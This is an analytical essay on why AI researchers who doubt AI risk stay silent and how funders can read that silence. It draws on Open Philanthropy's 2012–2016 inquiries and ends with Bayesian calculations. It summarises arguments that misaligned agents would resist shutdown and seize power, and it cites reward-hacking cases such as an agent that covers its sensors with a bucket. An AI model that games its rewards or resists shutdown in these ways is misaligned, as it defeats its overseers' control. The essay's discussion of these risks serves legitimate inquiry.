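# Why AI researchers who doubt AI risk decline to discuss it, and how funders can find critics

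## The question and the terms needed to follow it

Open Philanthropy, a grant-maker now called Coefficient Giving, began as an offshoot of the charity evaluator GiveWell. In 2016 it planned to make the dangers of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) a major priority, and its staff looked for AI researchers who would argue against the plan. Its leader, Holden Karnofsky, reported in *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* that they had requested 35 conversations and held 25. He wrote that a few prominent researchers whom they suspected of being highly sceptical had declined, and that most of the people they did meet had spent little time on the question.

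The episode raises a problem for funders without expertise in AI, who would normally rely on experts. When those experts do not endorse a cause, or will not discuss it, the funder has to decide whether their silence counts against it. Silence counts against a cause only to the extent that experts would be more likely to stay silent if the cause were mistaken than if it were sound. A funder would have good reason to stop if they knew that a silent researcher had found a decisive flaw and not bothered to write it down, but almost no reason either way if the researcher had never looked into the matter. When a researcher does not reply, the funder cannot tell these cases apart. Ten years later, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) describes a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier AI development,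 but a funder still has to guess at the views of those who do not answer.

### The claim that sceptics doubt

AI risk here means the claim that advanced AI could cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human control. The usual argument concerns AI agents, which are systems that have goals in the outside world and act in whatever way they expect to achieve them. Companies have commercial reasons to build such agents and to keep making them more capable. An agent is misaligned when its goals are undesirable from a human point of view, and alignment is the task of preventing this. A misaligned agent might do worse than fail at its job because of instrumental convergence, the idea that certain intermediate goals are useful for reaching a very wide range of final goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) lists candidates that include staying alive, gaining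 resources and information, and keeping one's options open, most of which amount to seeking power. For example, an agent cannot finish any task once someone switches it off. So a very capable misaligned agent would have reason to resist shutdown and gather resources, and humanity could lose control to it even if no one intended harm.

Misalignment on a small scale is easy to produce. The philosopher David Thorstad describes two well-known cases in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). In the first, researchers rewarded an agent for reducing the number of visibly dry tomato plants, and it learned to put a bucket over its head and stop watering. The reward was a poor measure of what the researchers wanted. In the second, an agent learned to open chests with keys but also acquired the goal of collecting keys. Where keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.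 The reward was reasonable, but the agent had learned a goal that matched it only under training conditions.

Sceptics doubt that faults like these could grow into a catastrophe. Thorstad sets out the full argument, following the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, as six claims about the decades to 2070:

- It will become possible and affordable to build powerful AI agents.
- There will be strong incentives to build them.
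- Aligned agents will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look attractive to deploy.
- Some misaligned agents will seek power over people in high-impact ways.
- The problem will grow until humanity has lost all power.
- That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

A sceptic needs to reject only one of these claims. Thorstad objects to the use of instrumental convergence in the middle of the list. In his 2012 version of this idea, the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that because some things, such as power, would help with many goals, many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people, fairness and the law. The case for AI risk needs the even stronger claim that agents will pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering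 humanity, and Thorstad argues that neither the informal arguments nor the leading mathematical theorems establish it.

A defender can answer that a misaligned agent might lack scruples like Thorstad's, so the strength of the objection depends heavily on how badly training can go wrong. Part of Thorstad's evidence is a conversation in which GPT-4o, now an old model, said it would not give all living humans tumours to cure cancer faster. A chatbot's statements about what it would do are weak evidence of how a capable agent would act. Still, Thorstad identifies the step he disputes and explains why it may fail, which makes the objection engagement rather than mere disagreement. Engagement means studying the arguments about AI risk closely enough to state and answer them, in public or in private. Dismissing the whole subject as science fiction does not qualify, even if the dismissal turns out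 to be right.

### Four groups that are easy to confuse

A sceptic is a researcher who thinks AI risk is very unlikely, or too distant or ill-defined to deserve priority. Many researchers who say nothing about AI risk are not sceptics, because they have never considered it. Karnofsky thought the culture and institutions of AI research gave people little incentive to consider it. Someone who works on image recognition, for example, can have a full career without needing an opinion on AI risk.

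Other researchers have considered the question and dismissed it in private. They may have heard the argument at a conference and found it silly or remote, and they may have thought about it for ten minutes or for several months. *AI Risk Skepticism* (Yampolskiy, 2021) separates commentators who seem unaware of the literature from those who have met only weak versions of the argument and rejected those. Yampolskiy is a computer scientist who thinks the danger is severe. He likens doubters to climate change deniers and attributes motives such as conflict of interest to them, so his categories are safer as a list of possibilities than as a diagnosis. Private dismissers still matter to a worried funder because, if experts hold a strong objection that nobody has published, they are the ones who hold it.

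Public critics are different because anyone can read their views, though some turn down particular invitations. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read a large survey that the research group AI Impacts had sent to AI researchers and declined to take part. He objected that many of the questions came from an "AI-doomer" perspective, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

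A critic who declines to debate AI risk may still discuss it in writing, so a refused debate alone does not show that the critic is silent. In 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander challenged the cognitive scientist Steven Pinker, one of the more vocal critics, to a public debate. According to Alexander's *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI* (2026), Pinker considered in-person debates confrontational and a poor way to seek the truth. Pinker instead replied in writing with four arguments, one of which was that intelligence is not a single quantity that one can extrapolate from animals through humans to an all-knowing machine. His reply, *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander* (2026), grants that the dangers of AI are real but warns that "doomerism" may be counterproductive. Two months later he returned to the subject at length in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026).

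A refusal means saying no to a specific request, as Dietterich and Pinker each did. An unanswered email is a non-response, and it may mean very little. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, received the same survey invitation as Dietterich and did not take part. She told Scientific American that she generally does not answer strangers who email to ask her for more work.

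Other critics do engage publicly, including Thorstad and the economist Robin Hanson. Coefficient Giving's *Professor Robin Hanson, Associate Professor of Economics, George Mason University* (2016) records that in April 2016 Hanson explained to this same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, why he doubted a "hard takeoff", in which an AI system's abilities increase very quickly. Neither Thorstad nor Hanson is an AI researcher, but the AI field also has vocal sceptics. Forlini's *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction* (2026) reports that view from LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, Gary Marcus (2026) disputes the prospect of extinction by 2030 but insists that AI is already doing harm, so doubt about AI risk should not be taken for indifference to other dangers.

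Some of the most detailed criticism comes from people sceptics would place on the other side of the debate. Katja Grace leads research at AI Impacts, the group whose survey Dietterich declined. Her *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022) lists gaps in the argument at length. One is that a system might usefully pursue a goal, such as making a supermarket chain profitable, without being the consistent maximiser that would seek control of everything.

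### Three explanations for silence

The hidden-counterargument hypothesis is the guess that experts are silent because they have strong objections they haven't bothered to state. It is a natural first thought, since physicists seldom publish rebuttals of perpetual-motion machines even though they have answers to them. In Open Philanthropy's *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, Karnofsky recalls holding a similar view of AI risk in 2012. He assumed that an important topic would have a community of real experts, and that these experts had strong counterarguments and were "simply not bothering to engage".

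Karnofsky later came to accept the non-engagement hypothesis, the guess that experts are silent because they have not studied the question. If so, there may be no community of experts to consult. He concluded that the subject did not naturally belong to any academic field, since it mixes technical and social considerations and was not relevant to any recognisable near-term problem.

The principled-refusal hypothesis is that experts have a view but stay out of the discussion because they think taking part wastes time or lends credibility to claims of AI risk. Survey designers have worried about this for years. The survey invitation reprinted in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) urged people to respond "even (or especially)" if they thought the exercise futile or misguided. In *Resistance Isn't Denialism*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) describes her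 own stance of this kind. She rejects the framing shared by AI's promoters and its "doomers", and wants attention on the harms of producing and using present systems. She denies that this amounts to opting out of the conversation.

These explanations lead to different expectations about what a silent researcher would do if someone approached them.

| Explanation | Asked in private | Offered payment for a critique | Shown the arguments |
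|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden counterargument | States a specific objection quickly, and colleagues asked separately give similar ones | Writes it up with little extra work | Barely changes view, and points to the flaw they already had in mind |
| Non-engagement | Talks willingly if there is time, but improvises and raises points that the literature already discusses | Has to start by reading, or declines because the fee does not make up for lost research time | May change view, in either direction |
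| Principled refusal | Declines, or talks mainly about what is wrong with the question or with the people asking it | Declines, perhaps more firmly because of where the money comes from, unless free to set the terms | Barely changes view, because the complaint is about priorities or framing |

A private conversation is the most informative of these, because it can bring out an objection if there is one. Responses to an offer of payment are harder to interpret. A well-paid industry researcher might turn down a fee for reasons unrelated to AI risk, and one who accepts might produce a clever critique they didn't believe before the offer. A reader whose view doesn't change might have a prepared answer or might reject the whole framing, so the funder would have to ask why.

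Different explanations could also apply to different researchers. Most of those who met Open Philanthropy's staff may not have studied the question, while those who declined may have had firm views. Karnofsky also got the impression that some researchers avoided the subject for fear of appearing unserious to others. This motive is compatible with all three explanations, because it could silence researchers who worry about AI risk as well as those who dismiss it.

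### Why a funder is badly placed to ask

Even a neutral interviewer would struggle to tell these explanations apart, and a funder is not neutral. Open Philanthropy's staff had already formed plans and background views when they asked researchers for feedback on them. A researcher who gets such a request may suspect that the decision is made and that objecting will change nothing. Those most opposed may also be wary because of possible regulation. Karnofsky feared that publicity about AI risk would bring premature regulation, and that researchers who opposed such regulation would become hostile to discussing the subject at all.

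Funding also makes it harder for a funder to hear criticism. Open Philanthropy became the main grant-maker in its field, with $330 million in grants by 2023. Campos and Schiff write in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector* that this funding let it express its strategic preferences and ideology through many channels. A researcher who hopes for a grant has a reason to soften criticism, and one who distrusts the funder has a reason to stay away, so the funder may hear less disagreement than exists. Having an outside group collect researchers' views does not fully solve this. Some researchers suspected the AI Impacts survey of bias, partly because Open Philanthropy and other organisations linked to effective altruism funded it. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with limited resources and has made AI risk one of its main causes.

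The funder also has to judge the criticism it receives, with help from advisers who tend to share its outlook. Karnofsky himself worried about an "echo chamber" in which his closest technical advisers and the effective altruism community reinforced his belief in the cause, though he did not think the concern fatal. Campos and Schiff relay a similar complaint from outside, that AI safety is a "near-monoculture". If such a group finds an objection unconvincing, the objection may be bad, or it may start from assumptions that nobody in the group holds.

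In many fields, a funder who had listened to the wrong people would eventually find out from the results. Environmental funders, for example, can measure water quality or carbon emissions. Campos and Schiff point out that extinction can happen only once and cannot be undone, so there are few or no cases to learn from. They add that even if no catastrophe comes, it will be hard to tell whether any grant helped to prevent it.

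## A funder's own record: Open Philanthropy from 2012 to 2016

In 2012 Karnofsky took experts' silence as strong evidence against AI risk, but by 2016 he thought it showed very little. He and his colleagues published blog posts, interview notes and reports during those years, so outsiders can see much of what they looked for and judge their conclusions.

### The missing endorsements

Karnofsky first heard about AI risk in 2007, the year he co-founded GiveWell, from people who admired Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Singularity Institute. The institute, now called the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), was a small charity devoted to the problem. Karnofsky was interested from the start, and in a 2010 GiveWell blog post he wrote that AI carried enormous risks and upsides and that it was a shame many people laughed off the discussion. He did not feel qualified to judge the institute's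 ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them and found hardly anyone with relevant expertise. In his 2016 retrospective, *Some Key Ways in Which I've Changed My Mind*, he recalls treating this as the most important fact about the institute, and as a sign that there were strong objections he had not yet heard.

In an interview with GiveWell (2011), the institute's representatives answered that Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal of their ideas. He found none and became a donor. Tallinn's search was a smaller, earlier version of Open Philanthropy's, but it was weak evidence that no good rebuttal existed, because a few days is a short time to find the best critic of an idea and the story comes from the organisation he ended up funding.

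Karnofsky talked to Tallinn himself later in 2011, and over the following months he came to think that he had found the missing objection.

### Tools and agents

In *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012), Karnofsky explained why GiveWell would not recommend the institute. One of his main objections was that the institute had neglected the difference between "tool" and "agent" AI.

His example of a tool was Google Maps. The software scores several routes on factors such as distance and traffic, then displays the best. A user who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore the advice. An agent would begin with the same kind of calculation, working out which action best achieves some measurable aim given the data it has, but it would then carry out that action rather than show the result to a person and explain it, as a tool does.

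In most software, the calculation and the action are separate pieces of code, so Karnofsky thought programmers could keep the calculation and leave out the action. He expected very advanced AI to work this way by default. If he was right, much of the usual argument for AI risk would not apply. A misaligned agent has a reason to resist shutdown, but a route planner has no reason to resist being closed or to trick its user into taking a particular road.

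Karnofsky considered the reply that people would build agents anyway to outrace their rivals. He answered that anyone reckless enough to do so would probably ignore the institute's safety theories. He thought agents were dangerous, and put the chance of a disastrous outcome above 90% even if 100 highly intelligent experts had checked an agent's design and declared it friendly to humans. But he doubted that anyone needed to build an agent, or that the institute's work would help.

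The distinction also seemed to explain the experts' silence. None of the institute's supporters had given Karnofsky a good reason to expect agents, while friends of his in technical fields often found the tool idea intuitive. He guessed that computer scientists with the relevant expertise had rejected the institute's case for a similar reason. His friends' reactions showed that the objection appealed to technical people, but not that AI researchers had already thought of it and stayed quiet because of it.

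### What researchers told GiveWell

Karnofsky moved to San Francisco in 2013 and began to meet more people who worked on AI. They gave him the impression that their colleagues were mostly uninterested in the institute's concerns but did not necessarily have concrete reasons to dismiss them. Though second-hand, this was his first real information about the people whose silence he had been interpreting.

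In January 2014 his team started a brief investigation. He wanted to know whether so few people were working on AI risk because others were justifiably confident that nothing needed doing yet, or whether people were failing to act when action might help. GiveWell published notes from conversations with three senior computer scientists. The notes are staff summaries of the main points, not transcripts.

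Tom Mitchell, who chaired the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, was the most doubtful. According to GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Mitchell on February 19, 2014* (2014), he thought advanced AI would probably not be a significant danger for the next 20 to 40 years. He was more worried about computer viruses and about how society handles private data. He pointed out that criminals have clear incentives to write destructive viruses, but researchers have few incentives to build an AI that threatens society. He could imagine an accident in the very long run, perhaps with a system that had a motive to hide its behaviour, and he thought it would make sense for researchers to think about the question at least a little.

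Thomas Dietterich, who later declined the AI Impacts survey, did speak to GiveWell. GiveWell's *A conversation with Tom Dietterich on April 28th, 2014* (2014) records that he saw no evidence that AI was likely to improve itself in an exponential chain reaction. He reasoned that most learning systems of the time could not run indefinitely because they ran out of memory. CALO, a military-funded digital assistant that he had worked on, filled its disks in about a week. Dietterich also saw little economic incentive to automate tasks that humans already perform well, which looks wrong now that several companies are trying to do so. Yet he doubted that AI researchers were the right people to assess safety. He compared them to the developers of jet propulsion, who may not have been well placed to predict whether others would use it to break speed records or to build bombers.

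Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, co-author of the field's standard textbook, did take AI risk seriously. In GiveWell's *A conversation with Stuart Russell on February 28, 2014* (2014), he suggested several reasons why his colleagues paid it little attention. Some associated the subject with science fiction and with fringe figures who lacked technical credentials. Some took talk of danger as an attack on their field by people who feared technology. Most were busy with research that mattered in the near term, and there was no technical framework for studying the long-term risks rigorously. He had run a workshop on "The Big Picture" in the late 1990s and came away thinking most people in the field did not want to focus on long-term impacts. Russell disagreed with these colleagues, so his account of their motives calls for some caution, particularly the claim that some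 felt attacked.

These notes give some support to the hidden-counterargument hypothesis. Mitchell and Dietterich had not published lengthy rebuttals of AI risk, but each could give specific reasons for doubt when asked. Their reasons were modest, though, and concerned timing, incentives and the limits of existing systems. Neither man concluded that the subject was not worth studying, and Dietterich said he would be happy to see a foundation pay for meetings about AI safety.

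Neither of them used Karnofsky's distinction as a reason not to worry, though both raised similar ideas. Dietterich mentioned that most mainstream research built specific tools for specific applications. Russell had considered something close to the tool idea and was still worried. He contrasted agents with "theorem-provers", systems that can only judge whether a statement is valid. He thought a superintelligent theorem-prover would still be dangerous, but that people's willingness to act on its answers would limit most of the danger.

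Russell and Dietterich also mentioned a panel on the long-term future of AI that the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence had convened in 2008–09. Dietterich, who sat on it, found it interesting but said it had produced few concrete results. As Russell remembered it, the panel's main conclusion was that the technology was too distant to worry about yet. The panel's subgroup on control, in a passage reprinted in a later report by Karnofsky's team, described overall scepticism about an "intelligence explosion" and a shared sense that more research would be valuable. Some leading researchers had therefore considered at least part of the case for AI risk and doubted it well before Open Philanthropy went looking for them.

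In June 2014 Karnofsky wrote that his best guess was now inaction despite a reasonable possibility that action would help.

### The reception of *Superintelligence*

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, published in 2014, influenced Karnofsky more than any of these conversations. He had skimmed it before publication and thought it was a clearer and more careful version of arguments the institute had been making for years without much success. He expected AI researchers to ignore it or pan it.

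The book offered a fair test of the hidden-counterargument hypothesis. Researchers might not bother to answer an obscure charity, but they had more reason to answer a prominent book that public figures were praising. If they had a strong objection, some of them would probably state it. Karnofsky recalls that he did not find the published criticisms compelling and that no AI researcher used anything like his tool argument. Friends in the field told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues were very unlikely to have had unstated answers to them. Russell also publicly agreed that there was a "value alignment problem".

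Russell's agreement should have counted for less than the other reactions, since he had already told GiveWell the same thing in February. The others were more informative, but they came only from people who chose to react. Researchers who thought the book silly could ignore it as easily as they had ignored the institute.

Much of the published criticism appeared in "The Myth of AI", an online discussion on Edge.org. Karnofsky's team considered it broadly representative of the arguments they had seen against worrying about AI, and found those arguments largely unconvincing. They agreed with Russell, a participant, that many contributors were attacking weak versions of the case for worrying. For example, contributors had argued that machines would not spontaneously become conscious and turn evil, when the serious concern was a machine that very competently pursues a badly specified goal.

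Russell put this concern in mathematical terms. Suppose a system controls n variables but its objective depends on only k of them. The system will often push the remaining variables to extreme values if doing so helps the objective even slightly. A factory controller told only to maximise output might drain the local river, because its objective doesn't include the river. An objection about evil machines does not address this argument, so the team had good reason to set such objections aside. But they were relying on one participant in the dispute to judge which of the others had missed the point.

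### The Puerto Rico conference

GiveWell paused its investigation when Karnofsky's team learned that the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with threats to humanity's survival, was planning a conference on AI. The conference took place in Puerto Rico in early 2015 and brought AI researchers together with people worried about the risk. An open letter followed, calling for more research to make AI systems "robust and beneficial". Russell, Dietterich and Mitchell were among those who signed it, along with Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio, Yann LeCun and the founders of the AI company DeepMind.

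The wider evidence, including reports from people who had been at the conference, persuaded Karnofsky that his old guess about "strong latent counterarguments" had been "falsified". The letter's wording was too broad for him to treat it as an endorsement of Bostrom's arguments.

That is a little too strong, because researchers who think a subject worthless are less likely to travel to a conference about it. The meeting brought leading researchers together with the people they supposedly disagreed with, so it was a good place for a decisive objection to surface, and apparently none did. That makes it much less likely that the field as a whole shared a strong objection, but it is weaker evidence about the views of those who didn't attend.

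Karnofsky had meanwhile lost confidence in the tool argument for technical reasons. He had been learning about reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize its reward, and which looked like it might produce agents more quickly and easily than tools. He had also assumed that a tool could show its user how it reached its conclusions, but systems based on deep learning, which uses large artificial neural networks, were very hard to inspect. He still thought that tools might work, but he saw a greater chance that they would prove impractical. These reasons did not depend on what experts were or were not saying, so someone could accept them and still think that he had read the experts' silence correctly in 2012.

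### The 2015 report

In August 2015 Karnofsky's team published their overall assessment. They wrote that they had made "fairly extensive attempts" to find people with sophisticated arguments that the risks were not worth preparing for. They had contacted senior computer scientists and attended the conference. They also invited readers to compare the Edge.org arguments with their own.

There is little public evidence that the team searched extensively. They named three senior computer scientists whose conversation notes they had published, though they added that not all of their notes were public. They also called the report a "shallow" overview, GiveWell's term for one where staff stopped after a fixed time, even if questions remained. The team also set opponents a demanding task. A small chance of a very large loss can justify some spending, so showing that catastrophe is unlikely isn't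 enough to show that it isn't worth preparing for.

The team admitted that they did not know whether the open letter's signatories meant to support research on losing control of advanced AI, which was one of many topics in a document linked to the letter. The report's most unusual argument was that the letter was a reason to lean towards concern either way. If the signatories did mean to support this research, that was a reason to take the problem more seriously. If they did not, signing without any public comment or disclaimer suggested that they had not engaged with the question, which implied that some of the people best placed to examine the risk were failing to do so.

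An argument that reaches the same conclusion whatever the facts are deserves suspicion. A researcher could also have considered AI risk, judged it remote, and signed because they wanted safer self-driving cars or better rules for autonomous weapons. Letters like this attract broad support because signers don't have to agree with everything in the background material. Mitchell signed about a year after telling GiveWell that AI risk would probably not be a significant concern for decades. LeCun, who now has "zero concerns" about human extinction, also signed.

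A more modest version of the argument is easier to defend. If experts have not studied a possible danger, their lack of alarm offers little reassurance. A funder may get good value from paying someone to study it because the subject is neglected, though that neglect doesn't make the danger any more likely.

Some researchers were willing to study AI risk when funding was available. The Future of Life Institute invited proposals for a grant programme backed by $10 million from Elon Musk, and received over 300 applications requesting nearly $100 million. Open Philanthropy joined as a co-funder. The response shows that the topic was not too disreputable for academics to work on, but a grant application is poor evidence of what the applicant believes about extinction.

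### Twenty-five conversations

When Open Philanthropy approached researchers in 2016, Karnofsky had believed for about a year that the risk was real. Open Philanthropy used the conversations to check a decision that was already well advanced.

Karnofsky reports that over a couple of months his staff contacted AI and machine learning researchers they did not already have strong relationships with, and put particular effort into finding sceptics and potential critics. They requested 35 conversations and had held 25 by the time he wrote. About three-fourths of these were with tenure-track academics or senior researchers at private laboratories, and the rest with students or junior researchers at leading departments and laboratories.

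The staff met fewer strong sceptics than they had expected, only "a couple", not counting the few suspected sceptics who declined. Most of the people they met seemed to have spent little time on the question but, to the extent that they had views, most seemed generally supportive of Open Philanthropy's views and goals. Karnofsky warned that they would not necessarily endorse everything he had written. Overall, the conversations made the staff "slightly" more positive about the cause.

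A slight change was about right. The staff looked for critics and mostly found people without settled opinions, which supports the non-engagement hypothesis for the researchers they met. The general support they heard was weak evidence of expert endorsement, both because most of these researchers had no settled opinions and because it is easy to support the goals of someone who proposes to fund more research in your field. Karnofsky does not say how many of the ten requests that had not led to a conversation were refused, how many went unanswered and how many were still waiting for a date.

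The published summary gives no example of what the highly sceptical researchers argued. Dewey (2017), in *Potential Risks from Advanced AI*, described the range of opinion a year later, when he ran Open Philanthropy's grants in this area. Some of the people he and his colleagues had met thought that alignment was so closely related to making AI systems useful that researchers would solve it along the way. They thought an early start might do no harm but was not urgent. Others saw many open problems that nobody knew how to approach and wanted work to begin at once. Dewey thought that most AI researchers were probably somewhere in between. The first position is a reasonable counterargument, since a company cannot easily sell a system that ignores what its customers want. The usual reply is that a system might behave well in every situation its makers test and fail in a more important one later.

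### A lower burden of proof

Karnofsky concluded from all this that no academic field was "the locus of relevant expertise" on AI risk, and that nobody had clearly put more thought into it than Bostrom and the staff of MIRI, the institute he had criticised four years earlier. He thought successful machine learning researchers had not necessarily had the time or inclination to reflect on the long-term risks of their work.

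Dewey's talk supports part of this. He could find no natural academic home for people who study how governments and companies should respond to advanced AI, but he thought the field of AI research already had people with the right skills for technical alignment work. Even if nobody was an expert on AI risk as a whole, some people were experts on questions it depends on, such as how easily training goes wrong.

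Time spent on a question is also an unreliable measure of expertise. Someone who finds the argument for AI risk convincing may devote a career to it, while someone who finds a flaw after a month will usually go back to their own research. A funder that looks for the people who have thought about the subject longest will therefore mostly find believers, whether or not the argument is sound.

Karnofsky also changed how he would judge future causes. He would be less inclined to treat a lack of expert endorsement as evidence that an argument was wrong, and would give more weight to arguments that the effective altruism community took seriously. He would set a lower "burden of proof" for concluding that an idea had failed to catch on because experts had not engaged with it, rather than because they had strong counterarguments. He would still refuse to bet on an unusual idea that he had not investigated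 thoroughly.

The new rule is a reasonable guide to what to investigate, but the argument for using it to decide what to fund rests heavily on a single case, which Karnofsky acknowledged was far from settled. Researchers also ignore plenty of bad ideas without studying them closely, so a funder that learns experts have not engaged with an idea still has to find out whether the idea is any good.

### How far outsiders can trust the record

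Open Philanthropy held the 2016 conversations in confidence, and many were short. Confidentiality probably made the researchers more candid, especially those who might later want a grant. But it also prevents outsiders from checking whether the staff understood an objection, or whether "generally supportive" was a fair description of a polite conversation. There are only three notes from 2014, but they are more useful for this purpose because readers can see what Mitchell and Dietterich doubted and judge their reasons.

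The staff also depended on advisers who already took AI risk seriously. In 2015, Karnofsky's organisation listed two scientific advisers: Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at Baidu and now head of the AI company Anthropic, and Jacob Steinhardt, then a doctoral student at Stanford. They helped choose the research areas the report recommended and reviewed some of its wording. Steinhardt also took part in the conversations with Mitchell and Russell. In a background post quoted in replies to a later post by Yudkowsky, Karnofsky described Amodei, Steinhardt and a third adviser, Chris Olah, as close friends. He added that all three were relatively junior and not a representative sample of researchers.

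The advisers supported the cause but also criticised some of the work on it. In a transcript published by MIRI (2013), Karnofsky tells the institute's staff that he, Amodei and Steinhardt often complained to one another about its strategy. The advisers could therefore spot weaknesses in how one organisation was tackling the problem, but they were less well placed to tell Karnofsky that the problem itself was misconceived.

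Karnofsky's worry about an echo chamber applies to his friends as well as his advisers. He shared a house with Nick Beckstead, who had come to Open Philanthropy from Bostrom's institute at Oxford and introduced him to some of the views he later adopted. Karnofsky thought his changing social circle had played a relatively minor part in his change of mind. But people are poor judges of this kind of influence on themselves, and he had begun looking to effective altruists for critical discussion, which made the influence harder to correct.

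Yudkowsky (2025) has since accused Open Philanthropy of the opposite fault. In December 2025, in *Contradict my take on OpenPhil's past AI beliefs*, he asked people with inside knowledge to challenge his belief that the funder had been far too relaxed about AI before ChatGPT's release in late 2022. He cited a 2020 report by Ajeya Cotra, whose median forecast put very advanced AI about 30 years away, and Joe Carlsmith's estimate of about a 5% risk of catastrophe. He suspected that the funder had settled on opinions that would not embarrass it in front of the people whose respect it wanted. If so, it was still deferring to respectable opinion long after Karnofsky said he had learned to rely on such opinion less.

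Several people disputed this. One respondent said that many of the funder's staff had expected AI sooner than Yudkowsky claimed and had put the risk above 10%. The respondent also had the impression that most of the funder's AI safety money had gone to work aimed at those more worrying scenarios. Toby Ord, an Oxford philosopher whose circle Yudkowsky had also criticised, described a 2017 exercise in which eight people wrote down when they expected human-level AI. Their median date was 2034.

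These replies show that opinion among Open Philanthropy's staff and associates was more varied than Yudkowsky had thought. They are weaker on his main question, whose opinions controlled the money, because that part of the defence rests largely on one person's impression. Yudkowsky is not neutral either, since MIRI had sought grants from the funder he was criticising. Most of the argument concerns the years after 2016, so it does not show that Karnofsky misreported his 25 conversations. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that a catastrophic accident with AI seemed to him unlikely overall, though possibly still important because of the stakes. By late 2022, according to another reply, he had little sympathy for anyone confident that the odds of an AI takeover were below 10%.

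## What a refusal can and cannot show

Karnofsky interpreted the experts' silence in opposite ways in 2012 and 2016, and the two interpretations depend on different assumptions about who stays silent. The short calculations below make those assumptions explicit. The counts of requests and conversations come from Open Philanthropy's 2016 record. Unless a source is named, the other inputs are illustrative and are not estimates of what AI researchers think or do.

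### A single refusal

Suppose a funder invites a researcher to discuss AI risk and the researcher says no. The funder wants to know whether the researcher is now more likely to hold a strong, unpublished objection. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, is simplest in terms of odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

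odds after the refusal = odds before the refusal × likelihood ratio

A refusal is evidence of a hidden objection only if people who have one refuse more often than people who don't. The likelihood ratio is the first group's probability of refusing divided by the second's.

Suppose that 20% of the researchers on the funder's list hold a hidden objection, and that they refuse with probability 0.3 while the others refuse with probability 0.4. The starting odds of a hidden objection are 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the likelihood ratio for a refusal is 0.3 ÷ 0.4 = 0.75, so the odds after a refusal are 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. To convert odds to a probability, divide them by one plus the odds, which gives 0.1875 ÷ 1.1875, or about 16%. The refusal has therefore slightly lowered the probability of a hidden objection, from 20% to about 16%.

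Researchers with a ready objection may be less likely to refuse, because they have something to say, while those who have never considered the subject may not want to spend an hour improvising in front of a grant-maker. But a researcher who thinks AI risk is obvious nonsense may not want to give it an hour either. If 60% of people with hidden objections refused and 40% of everyone else did, a refusal would raise the probability that someone has hidden objections from 20% to about 27%. To raise it to 50%, people with hidden objections would have to be four times as likely to refuse as everyone else, for example if 80% of them refused and only 20% of everyone else did.

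The few prominent researchers who declined in 2016 were people the staff already suspected of being highly sceptical. That suspicion belongs in the odds a funder assigns before considering the refusal. A funder who raises the odds because of a researcher's reputation, and again because "a known sceptic refused", has counted the reputation twice.

A refusal is even weaker evidence about whether the cause itself is mistaken, because people can sincerely hold strong objections that turn out to be wrong. Suppose, again for illustration, that 30% of researchers would hold a hidden objection if the cause were mistaken and 15% if it were sound. With the higher refusal rate of 0.6 for objectors and 0.4 for everyone else, the chance of a refusal is:

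- 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.46 if the cause is mistaken
- 0.15 × 0.6 + 0.85 × 0.4 = 0.43 if the cause is sound

The ratio is 0.46 ÷ 0.43, or about 1.07. A funder who first thought the cause had a 50% chance of being mistaken would move to about 52%. A researcher who declines but gives a reason in two sentences could easily move the funder further, because the funder can check the reason.

### Many silent experts

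Silence from a whole field might seem to be much stronger evidence than one researcher's refusal. Suppose k researchers hold the same strong objection and each publishes it with probability p, independently of the others. The chance that all of them stay silent is then (1 − p)^k.

If 20 researchers hold the objection and each has a probability p = 0.1 of publishing it, the chance that nobody publishes is 0.9^20, or about 12%. With p = 0.02, it is 0.98^20, or about 67%. If nobody holds the objection, the chance is 100%. Suppose a funder initially thinks it equally likely that 20 researchers hold the objection and that none does. After seeing that nobody has published it, the funder would put the chance that 20 researchers hold it at about 11% if p is 0.1, but 40% if p is 0.02.

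Karnofsky's 2012 guess required a very low p, and the reception of *Superintelligence* mattered because a famous book should have raised p. The calculation also works only if the funder recognises a strong published objection. A funder who wrongly finds every published criticism unconvincing will think researchers have stayed silent when they have not.

Independence is the weakest assumption. Researchers in one field share conferences, employers and ideas about what makes a colleague look foolish, so whatever keeps one of them quiet may keep the others quiet too. *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes a bystander effect in which nobody wants to be the first to express alarm, so everyone looks calm while waiting for someone else to speak. The post is about worried researchers, but a sceptic could also wait for a more senior colleague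 to write the rebuttal.

Suppose there is a 50% chance that the field's habits stop everyone from publishing, and a 50% chance that each of the 20 researchers independently has a 20% chance of publishing. Each researcher's overall chance of publishing is still 10%, but the chance that nobody publishes is now 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8^20, or about 51%, rather than the 12% we get if all their decisions are independent. With 100 researchers, the chance that nobody publishes is still about 50%, whereas the independent calculation puts it at about 0.003%.

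### Bounds on the 2016 conversations

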